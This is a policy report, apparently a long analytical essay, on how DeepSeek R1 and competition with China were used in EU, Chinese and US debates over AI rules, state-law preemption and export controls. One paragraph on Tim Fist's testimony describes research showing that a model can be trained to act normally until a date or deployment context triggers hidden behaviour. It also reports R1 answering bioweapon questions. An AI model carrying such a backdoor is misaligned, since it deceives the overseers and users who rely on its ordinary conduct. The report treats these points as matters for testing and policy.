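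The omnibus did not postpone the duties for the most capable models, and it gave more power to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises their developers. In 2023 Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments had asked the EU to regulate uses of AI rather than models. Three years later the EU was applying the rules on models and had postponed the main rules on uses. If fear of American or Chinese models drove the delay, the EU postponed the rules that least affect who builds the best model.

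### China's rules for generative AI

Chinese regulators published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, and a milder final version in July. The final version dropped the blanket licensing requirement and a clause on the truth and accuracy of output. Abiri calls that clause unrealistic because no developer could guarantee that a chatbot would never be wrong. Reuters, which Abiri quotes, called the final rules "far less onerous" and reported that they applied only to products for the public.

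Abiri sees the change as a Chinese version of Regulation Sacrifice, with Beijing relaxing its rules to keep up with America. That is plausible, but he acknowledges that the evidence is circumstantial, because Chinese officials deliberate in private and outsiders have to infer their motives from speeches and successive drafts. The speeches he quotes are weak evidence about the rules. President Xi told officials to seize the "high ground" in AI in 2018, years before ChatGPT. Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, accused "a certain developed country" of obstructing others' technology on 18 July 2023, after the final rules had come out. In the passages Abiri quotes, neither man names an American model or objects to a Chinese rule. Chinese companies had some opportunity to object, since the drafting process Chun and colleagues describe includes academics, start-ups and think tanks.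 But that process leaves no public file of submissions like the ones American agencies collect, so outsiders cannot match a Chinese company's claim about ChatGPT to the clause it wanted removed.

The July rules still apply, so it is wrong to say that Chinese developers face no rules. Besides the algorithm filing and security assessment, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has to keep its output in line with "core socialist values". Since September 2025 it has also had to label AI-generated content, visibly and in the file's metadata. No American developer has needed comparable federal clearance to open a chatbot to the public.

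A narrower version of the claim is easier to defend. These duties mostly concern what the public sees and do not cover a model that a company trains and keeps for its own use, whereas SB 1047's duties would have started before training. On enforcement, Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar whom Abiri cites, argues that China has been strategically lenient with its AI companies and that this may give them a short-term advantage over European and American ones. Her view and Abiri's are compatible if the authorities are strict about politics and relaxed about most other things.

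### Whether the gap closed

Softer rules did not keep most of Europe's leading AI start-ups competitive. Fortune (2025) wrote in January 2025 that Mistral was the only European start-up left that could plausibly compete with OpenAI and Google, down from several a year earlier. Aleph Alpha announced $500 million of funding in November 2023, during the dispute over the Act, but later gave up building leading models. It did so before any of the Act's duties for such models applied, so the cost of complying with them cannot be the reason. Fear of future rules might have deterred some investors, but CSIS points to a shortage of capital and computing power.

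Chinese companies did much better. The July 2023 rules were in force the whole time the American advantage on Chatbot Arena was shrinking. The easing that summer may have helped, and a strict licensing system might have slowed the companies down. But from August 2023 to August 2025, Chinese developers had to clear binding checks before launching a chatbot at home, while European developers had no duties under the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. The Chinese developers caught up and the Europeans did not. China also had more money, engineers and computing power, so the comparison does not show that rules are harmless, but it does suggest that they mattered less than those resources.

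In February 2024, two months after the deal on the EU AI Act, Mistral announced a partnership in which Microsoft would invest €15 million and Mistral would train and distribute its models on Microsoft's servers. Mistral had been negotiating with Microsoft while it lobbied for looser rules in the name of European independence, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*.

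## DeepSeek R1 and the submissions to the White House, January–March 2025

Andreessen Horowitz named no Chinese model when it warned California in August 2024 that Chinese companies were catching up. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1, which soon became well known in Washington. On 6 February the White House invited the public to propose measures for a national AI Action Plan. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all cited DeepSeek in their replies to support requests that partly contradicted one another.

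### What R1 was

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. This helps most with mathematics and programming. OpenAI had previewed the first well-known model of this kind, o1, in September 2024, but hid the full reasoning from users and did not publish the training method. DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3, a general model it had released in December, with reinforcement learning. The model tried problems whose answers a program could check, and training made it more likely to use approaches that had led to correct answers. DeepSeek published R1's weights under a licence that allowed commercial use, along with a paper on the method. R1's scores in mathematics and programming were close to o1's, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

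Public attention to R1 peaked on 27 January, a week after its release, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of how communities on that social network reacted. By then DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American download chart. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value that day, as investors worried that developers would need far fewer of its chips.

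Officials also worried about chips, because Washington intended its export controls to keep China behind. DeepSeek reported training V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip that Nvidia had made for China with slower connections than the H100 to comply with the American limits of 2022. In written answers to a House committee, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark later said that DeepSeek had probably obtained its H800s before tighter controls took effect in October 2023 (U.S. Congress, 2025). If so, R1 was weak evidence that the tighter controls had failed.

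### The $5.6 million training run

Much of the alarm came from a price. Newspapers reported that DeepSeek had built a rival to the best American models for under $6 million, a figure from its technical report on V3. The company multiplied the hours its chips had run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

| Stage of V3's training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
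| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final adjustment | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek did not actually pay this amount, because it trained the model on its own cluster of 2,048 chips. At $3 per chip-hour, the total would be $8.4 million. The company disclosed that the total excluded its earlier research and its experiments with designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, the purchase of the chips, the cost of running the model for users, and any benefit from distilling American models, which OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of doing.

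The figure also excluded the cost of turning V3 into R1, which DeepSeek first published in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after R1's release. That work took 147,000 H800 GPU hours, or $294,000 at the same rate of $2 an hour. An experimental forerunner called R1-Zero used 101,000 of those hours, preparing training data used 5,000, and R1 itself used 41,000. Including V3, the total is about $5.9 million, which still excludes the research behind either model.

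Many people compared the $5.6 million with American companies' total annual spending, which runs to billions, but a single American training run is a fairer comparison. In his January essay on DeepSeek, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and he put the gap between it and DeepSeek's model at about seven to ten months. He also estimated that the cost of reaching a given capability level falls about fourfold a year. If Sonnet cost $30 million, an equally good model would have cost roughly $9 million to $13 million seven to ten months later, about twice DeepSeek's figure. Amodei had a commercial interest in making DeepSeek look ordinary, but DeepSeek's own accounting also shows that the comparison with total spending was wrong.

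The low cost supports the claim that the American lead was fragile, since a rival with far less money could stay close. It is weaker evidence that safety rules would hold Americans back, because SB 1047 would not have covered a model as small as V3. The bill would have covered the largest American developers, who were planning much bigger training runs, but R1 was not evidence of how much it would have slowed them.

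### A question about burdens

Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on the day DeepSeek released R1. Three days later he signed his own, which called for an AI Action Plan within 180 days. Both decisions came before the panic of 27 January, so R1 cannot have caused the change of policy, although Sacks later cited R1 to justify it.

The request for comment that followed on 6 February invited arguments for fewer rules. According to NITRD, the federal office that collected the replies, it sought ideas for sustaining American dominance in AI and for keeping "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies.

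That same day, Matt Perault, head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, gave an interview for Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025). He called DeepSeek's release a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, and argued that the United States could not compete if companies had to follow different laws in each state. He also called rules on model development "a tax on math" and said that slowing development would put American companies at a disadvantage now that a Chinese model could compete with theirs. Instead, he wanted the government to enforce existing consumer protection, civil rights and antitrust law against harmful uses of AI.

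Perault, whose firm invests in start-ups, reasonably argued that a company without a lawyer will struggle with three conflicting state laws. But the laws his interviewer mentioned were Tennessee's protection for people's voices and likenesses and Colorado's rules against discrimination by algorithms. Neither requires developers to test whether a model could help with an attack. These laws may burden a founder as much as testing requirements would, but R1's capabilities have little bearing on whether they are worth having.

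### OpenAI's submission

OpenAI replied on 13 March with a 15-page document that opens with a five-page covering letter from Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs. Lehane (2025) called R1 "at best on par with several US models" and wrote that it mattered "as a gauge of the state of this competition". His judgement of R1's quality was fair, since OpenAI had announced a stronger successor to o1 a month before R1 appeared. A few paragraphs later he concluded that DeepSeek "shows that our lead is not wide and is narrowing".

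Lehane listed four advantages he thought China had. Its government can marshal resources quickly, and it can press countries that need its infrastructure money to adopt Chinese AI. The other two come from rules in democratic countries, namely copyright law and what he called "regulatory arbitrage". That term normally means moving a business to wherever the rules are weakest, but Lehane meant that Chinese developers gain when American states pass laws that are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones.

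In exchange for working with the federal government, OpenAI wanted "relief from the 781 and counting proposed AI-related bills" in the states. Under its proposal, the Commerce Department would run a partnership, perhaps through a "reimagined" US AI Safety Institute, in which companies could have their models tested on a "purely voluntary and optional" basis. Participants would get liability protection, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI cited SB 1047 as an example of such a rule.

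With the steps that OpenAI left unstated filled in, the argument from R1 to this request looks like this:

1. R1 is about as good as several American models.
2. The American lead is therefore small and shrinking.
3. State laws bind American developers more tightly than Chinese ones.
4. Complying with those laws would slow American developers enough to endanger the lead.
5. A voluntary federal programme would control the risks well enough without the state laws.
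6. Congress should therefore exempt participating companies from state laws on frontier-model security.

OpenAI had reasonable grounds for saying that the lead was small. To show that it was shrinking, the company needed measurements from at least two dates, and it gave none, although the Chatbot Arena figures would have helped. OpenAI was also right that a state would find it hard to enforce a law against DeepSeek, especially once people had downloaded the weights.

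Lehane's only claim about delay was that state laws "could" impose burdensome requirements that "may" hinder competitiveness. OpenAI did not estimate the delay or expense any law would cause. In March 2025 it could not have measured the effect of a law like SB 1047, because Newsom had vetoed that bill and no state had a similar law in force. Preemption could therefore have prevented a future delay, but it could not have made anyone faster at the time.

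The 781 bills don't fill the gap, because bills are not laws and many of these dealt with subjects such as deepfakes and discrimination. Citing the total also leaves the scope of the request unclear. Relief from all 781 would be a sweeping change, while preempting only laws on frontier-model security would leave most of the bills untouched.

OpenAI did not argue that voluntary testing would control the risks as well as a binding law, or explain what would happen if a test showed that a model was dangerous. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but under OpenAI's plan a company could apparently release such a model anyway, or decline the test and give up the legal protection.

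There is a good case for the plan that doesn't depend on R1. Federal agencies hold classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that no state regulator has. One expert tester could also test models better than several state offices, and after Trump rescinded Biden's order, no federal rule required developers even to report their own safety tests. Lehane told Insurance Journal (2025) that companies that let the institute review their models would receive protections in return, including preemption. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how thorough the reviews are. Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, noted that the administration had gutted the institute through mass firings.

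DeepSeek's name appears eight times in the document, seven times in the covering letter and once in the section on copyright, but not in the section that asks for preemption. OpenAI (2025) also left DeepSeek out of the summary of the same proposals it published for general readers that day. According to both documents, the proposals either came from or updated OpenAI's *Economic Blueprint*, which the company had released a week before R1. OpenAI had also been arguing for federal rather than state rules since the fight over SB 1047, so R1 did not give it the idea, though it may have made the request more urgent.

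OpenAI used DeepSeek to support a much bolder prediction about copyright. Lehane wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted work and Americans could not, but he made no such prediction about state safety laws.

Some of his complaints about DeepSeek could also support an argument for more safety rules. He wrote that its models more readily explained how to commit identity fraud and other crimes, and that the Chinese government could compel DeepSeek to manipulate them. He also called the company "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available", without giving evidence of a subsidy, and warned that its users gave up their privacy. People who use DeepSeek's app do face that risk, but a business that runs the downloaded weights on its own servers need not send DeepSeek any data. OpenAI suggested that allied countries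 could ban Chinese models that violate users' privacy as a condition of getting American chips. It wanted lighter rules for American models and stricter ones for Chinese models, which is consistent if the danger comes mainly from who controls a model. But SB 1047 dealt with dangers that do not depend on the developer's nationality, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon.

### What the other companies wanted

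Anthropic (2025) submitted its response on 6 March. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) is dated 13 March, the same day as OpenAI's. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) summarised Andreessen Horowitz's submission on 14 March in *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*. Meta gave its submission to the technology newsletter Platformer, which quoted it in *America crafts an AI action plan*.

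| Submission | Names DeepSeek? | What DeepSeek is supposed to prove | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, by Lehane | Yes | The American lead is small and shrinking | Voluntary federal testing; preemption of state laws on frontier-model security |
| Anthropic | Yes | Anyone can get a model that answers questions about biological weapons | Federal capacity to test models; mandatory tests if there is evidence of critical risk; tighter chip controls |
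| Meta, quoted by Platformer | Yes | Chinese models will set the standard if American open models are not available | No export controls on open models |
| Andreessen Horowitz, by Ramaswamy and colleagues | Yes | Other countries catch up when America neglects competitiveness | Federal leadership on AI models; no burdensome rules on developing them |
| Google | Not in its case for preemption | Nothing | Preemption of state laws on frontier models, with a national framework |

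Writing for Andreessen Horowitz, Ramaswamy and colleagues made the strongest causal claim, that R1 had shown how "failing to prioritize competitiveness" may slow American development and let other nations catch up. R1 showed that a Chinese company had nearly caught up. To blame this on American policy, the firm would have to name a policy that slowed American developers in 2023 or 2024, but its summary mentions no project that Biden's reporting requirement delayed. DeepSeek's published methods, its engineers and the chips it had bought explain its progress without any American mistake. The firm did leave states a role in policing harmful conduct within their borders.

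Google also asked for preemption of state laws, but did not cite DeepSeek in support. It wrote that America's lead was "not assured" and that a patchwork of state laws would slow development. Its request was more complete than OpenAI's in one respect, because it asked Congress to replace state laws with a "unified national framework" for frontier models, focused on national security. The request left open how strict that framework would be. Google opposed holding developers responsible when customers misuse their models, and Just Security, which compared the submissions, reports that it also opposed mandatory disclosures that could reveal trade secrets.

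R1 supports Meta's request better than it supports OpenAI's. Meta feared that the government would restrict the release of open-weight models. It wrote that export controls on such models would end up "allowing Chinese companies like DeepSeek to set the AI standard" for the world. R1 was free, capable and easy to modify, so developers who lost access to Meta's Llama models could have switched to it. Meta still needed evidence that they would, and that Chinese standards would do more harm than open American models could. Platformer pointed out that researchers had used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military, which Meta did not mention.

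Other groups also defended open models by pointing to China. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wrote that DeepSeek was already a preferred choice for many developers in Africa, according to Just Security. The center opposed "undue restrictions" on American open models but wanted to keep the AI Safety Institute and give it a clearer focus. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, proposed that the United States release versions of Chinese open models with the censorship removed.

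### The same release as a reason for testing

Anthropic cited R1 as a reason to expand government testing. Its researchers had found that R1 answered most of their questions about making biological weapons, even when the wording made a malicious purpose obvious. Anthropic concluded that the government needed to be able to assess any powerful model quickly, "foreign or domestic". It asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute and to have federal agencies develop security tests with AI companies.

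Anthropic wrote that DeepSeek did not yet show capabilities that directly mattered for national security. A model that agrees to answer a question about a weapon may still give an answer that is useless or freely available. Anthropic reported a more worrying trend in its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had become better at supporting some aspects of biological weapons development. This weakened the argument that R1 showed safety rules to be futile, because the available evidence suggested that the dangerous skills were developing in American models, which American rules could cover.

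Anthropic argued that the government first had to be able to gather evidence of critical national security risks, and that developers "should be required" to test their systems if there was such evidence. OpenAI wanted testing to stay voluntary and wanted protection from states that might require it. The two companies agreed that the government should examine foreign models.

Anthropic also asked for controls on Nvidia's H20, a chip made for sale to China. The H20 is weaker than the H100 for a model's initial training but very good at generating text, and the kind of reinforcement learning that produced R1 requires a model to generate huge numbers of attempted solutions. Anthropic did not name R1 in that part of its submission, but Amodei had argued in January that DeepSeek's progress made chip controls more important. The Center for Data Innovation, by contrast, told the White House that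 the controls were hurting American companies "without meaningfully slowing China's progress".

If China is catching up, tighter chip controls are at least as natural a response as weaker safety rules. The controls are meant to slow China directly, whereas dropping a safety rule helps only if the rule was slowing American developers down. Anthropic would benefit commercially from the controls, just as OpenAI would from preemption, so neither company's preference settles which policy is better.

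### Critics of the submissions

Dean Ball, then at the libertarian Mercatus Center, told The Verge Today (2025) that OpenAI's proposal for preemption "confuses me a little bit". The article explained that a federal law normally displaces state laws by setting a national rule, but OpenAI had proposed no rule to replace the ones it wanted to remove. Ball was not hostile to the industry, and he would soon join the White House office that wrote the plan. OpenAI did not respond to the publication's request for comment.

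A patchwork of state laws is a reason to have one federal rule, and OpenAI called for one when it opposed SB 1047. Its 2025 proposal, however, would have left participating companies with no binding state or federal safety rule for frontier models.

Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who supported preemption, acknowledged that possibility. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025), he wrote that Congress could either set standards for frontier models or just stop the states from setting their own. He cited DeepSeek and Manus as breakthroughs that were rapidly closing the gap between China and the United States. Manus, an AI agent launched by a Chinese start-up that month, ran partly on Anthropic's Claude, so it was poor evidence that China no longer needed American models. Roberts's better argument was that states' limited expertise leaves them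 badly placed to regulate a technology closely tied to national security. He also admitted that Congress would struggle to define which laws to displace.

Platformer accused OpenAI and Meta of using DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before anyone had heard of it. OpenAI's own account of where its proposals came from supports this, so R1 did not persuade the companies. The proposals could still be right, since new evidence can strengthen an old argument. The newsletter also pointed out that Anthropic used DeepSeek to make its case, presenting AI risks as national security problems to suit the administration. The newsletter's author disclosed that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic.

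Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, told GZERO Media (2025) that the companies were ignoring well-documented risks in decisions about housing, jobs and immigration. These harms come from AI that companies and agencies already use, and Chinese models do not make them less likely. In the same article, Cole McFaul, an analyst at Georgetown University, agreed with the companies that American leadership in AI was "a national security imperative", but his centre's submission combined that goal with measures to reduce risks.

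### Ten thousand responses

The government published 10,068 responses in April. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many mention DeepSeek. The largest analysis, *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), covered every response. It used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to sort them by type of author and by two of six outlooks on AI, such as "accelerationist" or "safety advocate". The researchers first compared Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and the two models' classifications matched about 99 percent of the time on type of institution and about 85 percent on outlook. They discarded 485 responses without useful policy content, which left 9,583, and examined 45 submissions from organisations in depth.

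An analysis that used Gemini to label the submissions found that the technology industry generally favoured minimal regulation, while civil society was more open to rules that reduce risk. Safety advocacy was largely absent from the industry's submissions, with Anthropic a notable exception. The labels do not show how many submissions mentioned DeepSeek. Gemini's instructions listed "compete with China" as a typical accelerationist phrase, but also said to label comments that stressed international competition "national security hawk". A submission citing R1 could therefore have received either label or neither.

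The Institute for Progress, a think tank, used AI to extract the recommendations from all the submissions and put them in a searchable database for researchers and policymakers. The database is more useful for finding out what people wanted than why they wanted it. A search for "DeepSeek" would count OpenAI's request for preemption and Anthropic's request for testing alike, so a useful count would have to record what each submitter asked for.

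The White House published its plan in July 2025. The plan directed the Commerce Department's testing body, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to evaluate both American frontier models and Chinese ones, as OpenAI and Anthropic had each suggested. The plan did not directly call for preempting state laws, according to American Action Forum's *The AI Action Plan*. A plan could not have displaced those laws anyway, and OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its submission that preemption "will require an act of Congress". When Trump announced an executive order against state AI laws that December, National Law Review cited the footnote as a possible legal problem for him.

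## Testimony in Congress and the proposed ban on state AI laws, April–July 2025

In its March submission, OpenAI noted that only Congress could override state AI laws. By mid-May a House committee had approved a ten-year ban on enforcing them, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Between April and June, four congressional hearings took evidence on AI competition with China. Most witnesses who described the American lead called it small or said it was gone, but they proposed very different responses, including a ban on state laws, tighter chip controls, faster building permits and more government testing.

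### "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive", 8 April

A subcommittee of the House science committee heard four witnesses on DeepSeek. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the strongest claim about Chinese competition. The first heading in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025) is "China Has Caught Up." He wrote that DeepSeek's R1 competed well with the leading American models at a lower cost, and that three more Chinese companies had followed within two months: Alibaba with a new Qwen model that outperformed R1, Tencent with a model that beat both on many tests, and the start-up Manus with an AI agent.

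Four releases are better evidence of a trend than one, but several of Thierer's comparisons were between Chinese models. Those comparisons are better evidence of fierce competition within China than of anyone having reached the American frontier.

He then recommended eight policies, including more energy, more skilled immigration and support for open-source AI. One was a national framework that "preempts or puts a moratorium on" nearly 1,000 state and local AI proposals. He linked this to R1 by warning that "fear-based policies" must not hold back American AI, "or else China wins". He gave no example of a state law that had slowed a developer. Like OpenAI in March, he was counting bills that were not yet law.

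Thierer had also called for a moratorium before R1 existed, in an article published in May 2024. At about that time, by his own account, he told another congressional committee how lucky America was that its developers were "firmly in the driver's seat". He recommended the moratorium when he thought the American lead was secure, so R1 was not his reason for wanting it, though he could reasonably say that a shorter lead made it more urgent.

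The subcommittee's chairman, Jay Obernolte, first asked about state bills. According to the R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*, Thierer suggested copying a 1998 law that barred certain state taxes on the internet for ten years. When a congressman from Utah asked how China's progress should affect regulation, Thierer praised Utah's approach, which included a "sandbox" where companies can experiment under relaxed rules. So he objected only to restrictive state AI policies and to having many that conflict.

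Gregory Allen of CSIS made a more modest claim about R1. He judged DeepSeek's January models comparable to the best American ones of summer 2024, and thought the press coverage was out of proportion to the technical achievement. He also drew a different conclusion, which mainly concerned chips. Nvidia had stayed within the export limits of October 2022 by selling chips with slower connections, such as the H800, to China. Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not ban those chips until October 2023. By 2024 smugglers were also moving large numbers of the better H100s into China.

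Allen wanted more money, staff and technology for the Commerce Department bureau that enforces the export controls. His evidence supports this request much better than Thierer's supports a moratorium, because Allen described how chips had reached China and which agency could have stopped them. However, he relied heavily on anonymous sources, and parts of his account suggest that controls only delay China. DeepSeek had designed its methods to suit chips with slow connections, and Allen expected China's leading chipmaker to greatly expand its production of advanced chips by the end of 2025. Thierer said at the same hearing that "traditional containment strategies won't work". Allen did not mention state AI laws in his testimony.

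In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, Fist (2025), of the Institute for Progress, called the comparison with Sputnik that Thierer and many others had made "rhetorically powerful, but technically misleading". He argued that Sputnik was a leap ahead, while DeepSeek's best work matched American models from about eight months earlier. DeepSeek also relied on American chips and research and gave its models away, whereas the Soviets had built Sputnik with their own technology and kept it secret.

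Fist was more worried about what might be hidden in those free models. Researchers at Anthropic had shown that a developer can train a model to behave normally until a certain date, or until it detects that it is running inside a particular organisation, and then act differently. Nobody had a good way to find such a backdoor. He therefore wanted a government team to assess foreign models before they made headlines, and a research programme on the scale of the Human Genome Project to work out how AI models reach their answers. He also supported export controls.

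His request for a testing team follows from the risk he described. His argument that more reliable American models would win customers around the world was less convincing. By his own figures, people had downloaded DeepSeek's models over 12 million times, half as often as Meta's, even though DeepSeek's chatbot suppressed some topics and repeated Chinese propaganda. Many users evidently cared more about price and performance than reliability.

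The fourth witness was Julia Stoyanovich, director of the Center for Responsible AI at New York University, who testified about what DeepSeek meant for national security and American competitiveness, according to the ADM+S Centre's *DeepSeek and the Future of AI* (2025). The witnesses differed over export controls but stressed the need for sustained investment in science and technology, including a reversal of recent budget cuts, according to Akin's *House Science Convenes Hearing on DeepSeek* (2025). Zoe Lofgren, who had opposed SB 1047 the year before, agreed. She criticised the administration's cuts to federal science agencies and feared more at the National Science Foundation and at NIST, the standards agency that housed the government's AI testers, TechTarget reported. Basic research usually takes years to produce results, so funding it was a sensible response to a long competition with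 China but could do little about an eight-month gap.

### Altman and the Senate, 8 May

A month later the Senate commerce committee heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, Michael Intrator of the data-centre company CoreWeave, and Brad Smith of Microsoft. It was Altman's first testimony in two years, and he faced a mostly friendly audience, according to Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*

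The chairman, Ted Cruz, asked each of them whether America or China was winning and how close China was. The four answers in the transcript, the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), were similar, and none included a figure in months. Altman said he believed American models were the best in the world, but that it was "very hard to say how far ahead we are" and "not a huge amount of time". Su said America led in chips and China was catching up. Intrator said America was ahead in computing infrastructure, and Smith said the race was close and would probably stay close.

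Each also recommended something that would help their own company. Intrator, who builds data centres, wanted faster permits and more electricity. Su and Smith wanted it to be easier to sell American chips and AI services abroad. Smith argued that because only 4 percent of the world's people live in the United States and 18 percent in China, the winner would be the country whose technology the other 78 percent adopted. That argument does not depend on whose model is best. But he wrote that other countries will use American AI only if they can trust it. If he is right, a safety rule that made American models more trustworthy could help the United States compete.

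Cruz then asked how harmful it would be to create a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI" like Europe's. Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous." Two years earlier, he had asked the Senate for an agency that would license powerful models. In the blog post *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, thezvi guesses that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with a changed mood. Altman said he had become more afraid of policy going too far as he had "learned more about how the world works".

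Altman may have been right about prior approval, since a regulator that must approve every model could delay one for months. Cruz presented SB 1047 as an example of this kind of rule, saying it would have created "essentially a California DMV [the state's vehicle registration office] for AI model registration", but the bill would not have required developers to get an official's approval before releasing a model. The EU's duties for the most capable models do not require such approval either. Cruz also said the bill had been "overwhelmingly defeated", but both houses of the legislature passed it before Newsom vetoed it.

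China requires companies to get clearance before opening a chatbot to the public, and its developers still narrowed the gap with America. It is therefore an overstatement to call prior approval in general "disastrous", though a slow or unpredictable approval process could do serious harm.

Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, said he didn't think anyone on his side was proposing European-style preapproval, and asked whether the companies could be left to regulate themselves. Altman replied, "No. I think some policy is good," and compared AI with air travel, where passengers want to trust that somebody has tested the plane. He had already agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules based on the level of risk made sense. The other three witnesses thought America needed NIST to set standards, which Altman considered helpful but not necessary.

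Altman opposed licensing and early standards, but not every safety rule. Smith warned against preapproval "including at state levels", and Intrator said a patchwork of rules would cause friction. Supporters of a moratorium could cite both Smith and Intrator, but only Intrator's remark applied to state laws in general.

DeepSeek was a small part of the case for lighter rules. Cruz named no Chinese model in his opening statement, and Altman did not mention China in his prepared statement, although OpenAI had named DeepSeek eight times in its March submission. Senator Ted Budd brought up DeepSeek because he feared that developers in poorer countries would build on Chinese open models. Altman agreed that America should lead in both open and closed models.

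### The moratorium and its defenders, 21 May

The week before its next hearing, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the ban as part of a large budget bill. For ten years, the ban would have stopped state and local governments from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI models, AI systems or automated decision-making. General laws against fraud or discrimination would still have applied to AI, and states could have kept laws whose main purpose was to make AI easier to deploy. The ban would have blocked any new law like SB 1047. It would also have blocked laws on deepfakes in elections and on the use of AI in hiring or health insurance, which this report does not count as safety rules. Congress had no general AI law ready to replace the state laws.

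At the hearing, Obernolte said the ban was in the budget bill because state legislators had introduced over 1,000 AI bills in five months, and he feared that state laws would interfere with the bill's $500 million plan to bring AI into federal agencies. He added that small companies could not cope with so many different laws, though large ones could. He said nobody wanted the ban to last ten years and that he would love to see it last "months, not years". The ten-year term, he said, was meant to push everyone to negotiate a federal law. He mentioned American "dominance in AI" near the end, but he did not mention China or any Chinese model at any point.

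Other Republicans did bring up China. The subcommittee's chairman, Gus Bilirakis, warned that heavy regulation risked handing leadership to China, which was "close on our heels". Three people mentioned DeepSeek during the hearing, according to the transcript, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026). Diana Harshbarger, a Republican from Tennessee, said it was misleading to treat DeepSeek as proof that computing power no longer mattered. Thierer listed it among China's new models.

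Only the full committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, tied DeepSeek directly to a safety rule. He feared that Americans would have to send their algorithms to an agency like the Food and Drug Administration and wait for approval, "while China is just turning them out", and added, "And we saw what happened with DeepSeek." He said the Chinese company's chips were worse than America's, but its success "should wake us all up". He did not name a state that had such an approval process or was about to adopt one. Another Republican asked whether America risked creating a "permission culture". Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, who supported the moratorium, replied, "I don't know that we are at risk of doing that here yet," though he thought the states were heading that way.

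Harshbarger also complicated the claim that rules bind only Americans by pointing out that China's 2023 regulations exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. She asked whether American developers could count on the same certainty. Thierer answered that China was catching up and had its own regime of censorship and control. But China, as she described it, regulated AI while telling its developers clearly what the rules did not cover, and Congress could do the same in a federal law.

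Supporters of the ban often talked about Europe. Heather said that in 2024 America had attracted 12 times as much private AI investment as China and produced 40 leading models, compared with China's 15 and Europe's 3. He blamed Europe's weakness on regulation and warned that American states were copying its rules. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, replied that European law had nothing in common with what the states were doing. She said about half of all state proposals dealt with deepfakes, and many others only required companies to tell people when AI was making decisions about them.

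Heather's best argument was that the EU would not let each member country regulate AI separately. But the EU replaced national rules with a common law, while the moratorium would have suspended state laws without replacing them. He also warned that European disclosure rules could expose companies' technical secrets to Chinese competitors. Such a leak could shrink the American lead even if complying with the rules took no time. But a legislature can guard against this by letting developers redact the safety protocols they publish, as SB 1047 did.

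Gabe Evans, a Republican from Colorado, asked Heather for data on what a patchwork of state laws would cost. Heather had none, and said it was too early because most of the state laws were not yet in force. The only compliance figure he could offer, which Guthrie had also used, was an estimate of €330,000 to meet one requirement of the EU's AI Act. That would be a heavy burden for a two-person startup but trivial for a company training a frontier model. The moratorium's supporters had evidence that some rules could hurt small businesses, but no measurement showing that state laws were slowing the developers who competed with DeepSeek.

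Thierer repeated his case for a moratorium, saying that over-regulation would "undercut our Nation's efforts to stay ahead of China". In April he had written that China had caught up. *Adam Thierer Testimony*, the written version, mentions DeepSeek only in the notes. His strongest evidence came from Colorado, where Governor Jared Polis had signed a broad AI law in 2024 and now supported a federal moratorium because he thought the law too complex. Polis's change of mind is a good reason to doubt that law. But the law regulates the use of AI in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing, so his change of mind has little bearing on whether a state should require tests for dangerous capabilities.

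Marc Bhargava of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm, gave the most direct estimate of the lead. He said many Chinese models were "85 to 90 percent of the way there" but did not explain how he had measured this. He added that falling behind by even a few months mattered because models changed every three to six months. He preferred one federal framework to many state ones, and Obernolte counted him as a supporter of the moratorium "with some caveats".

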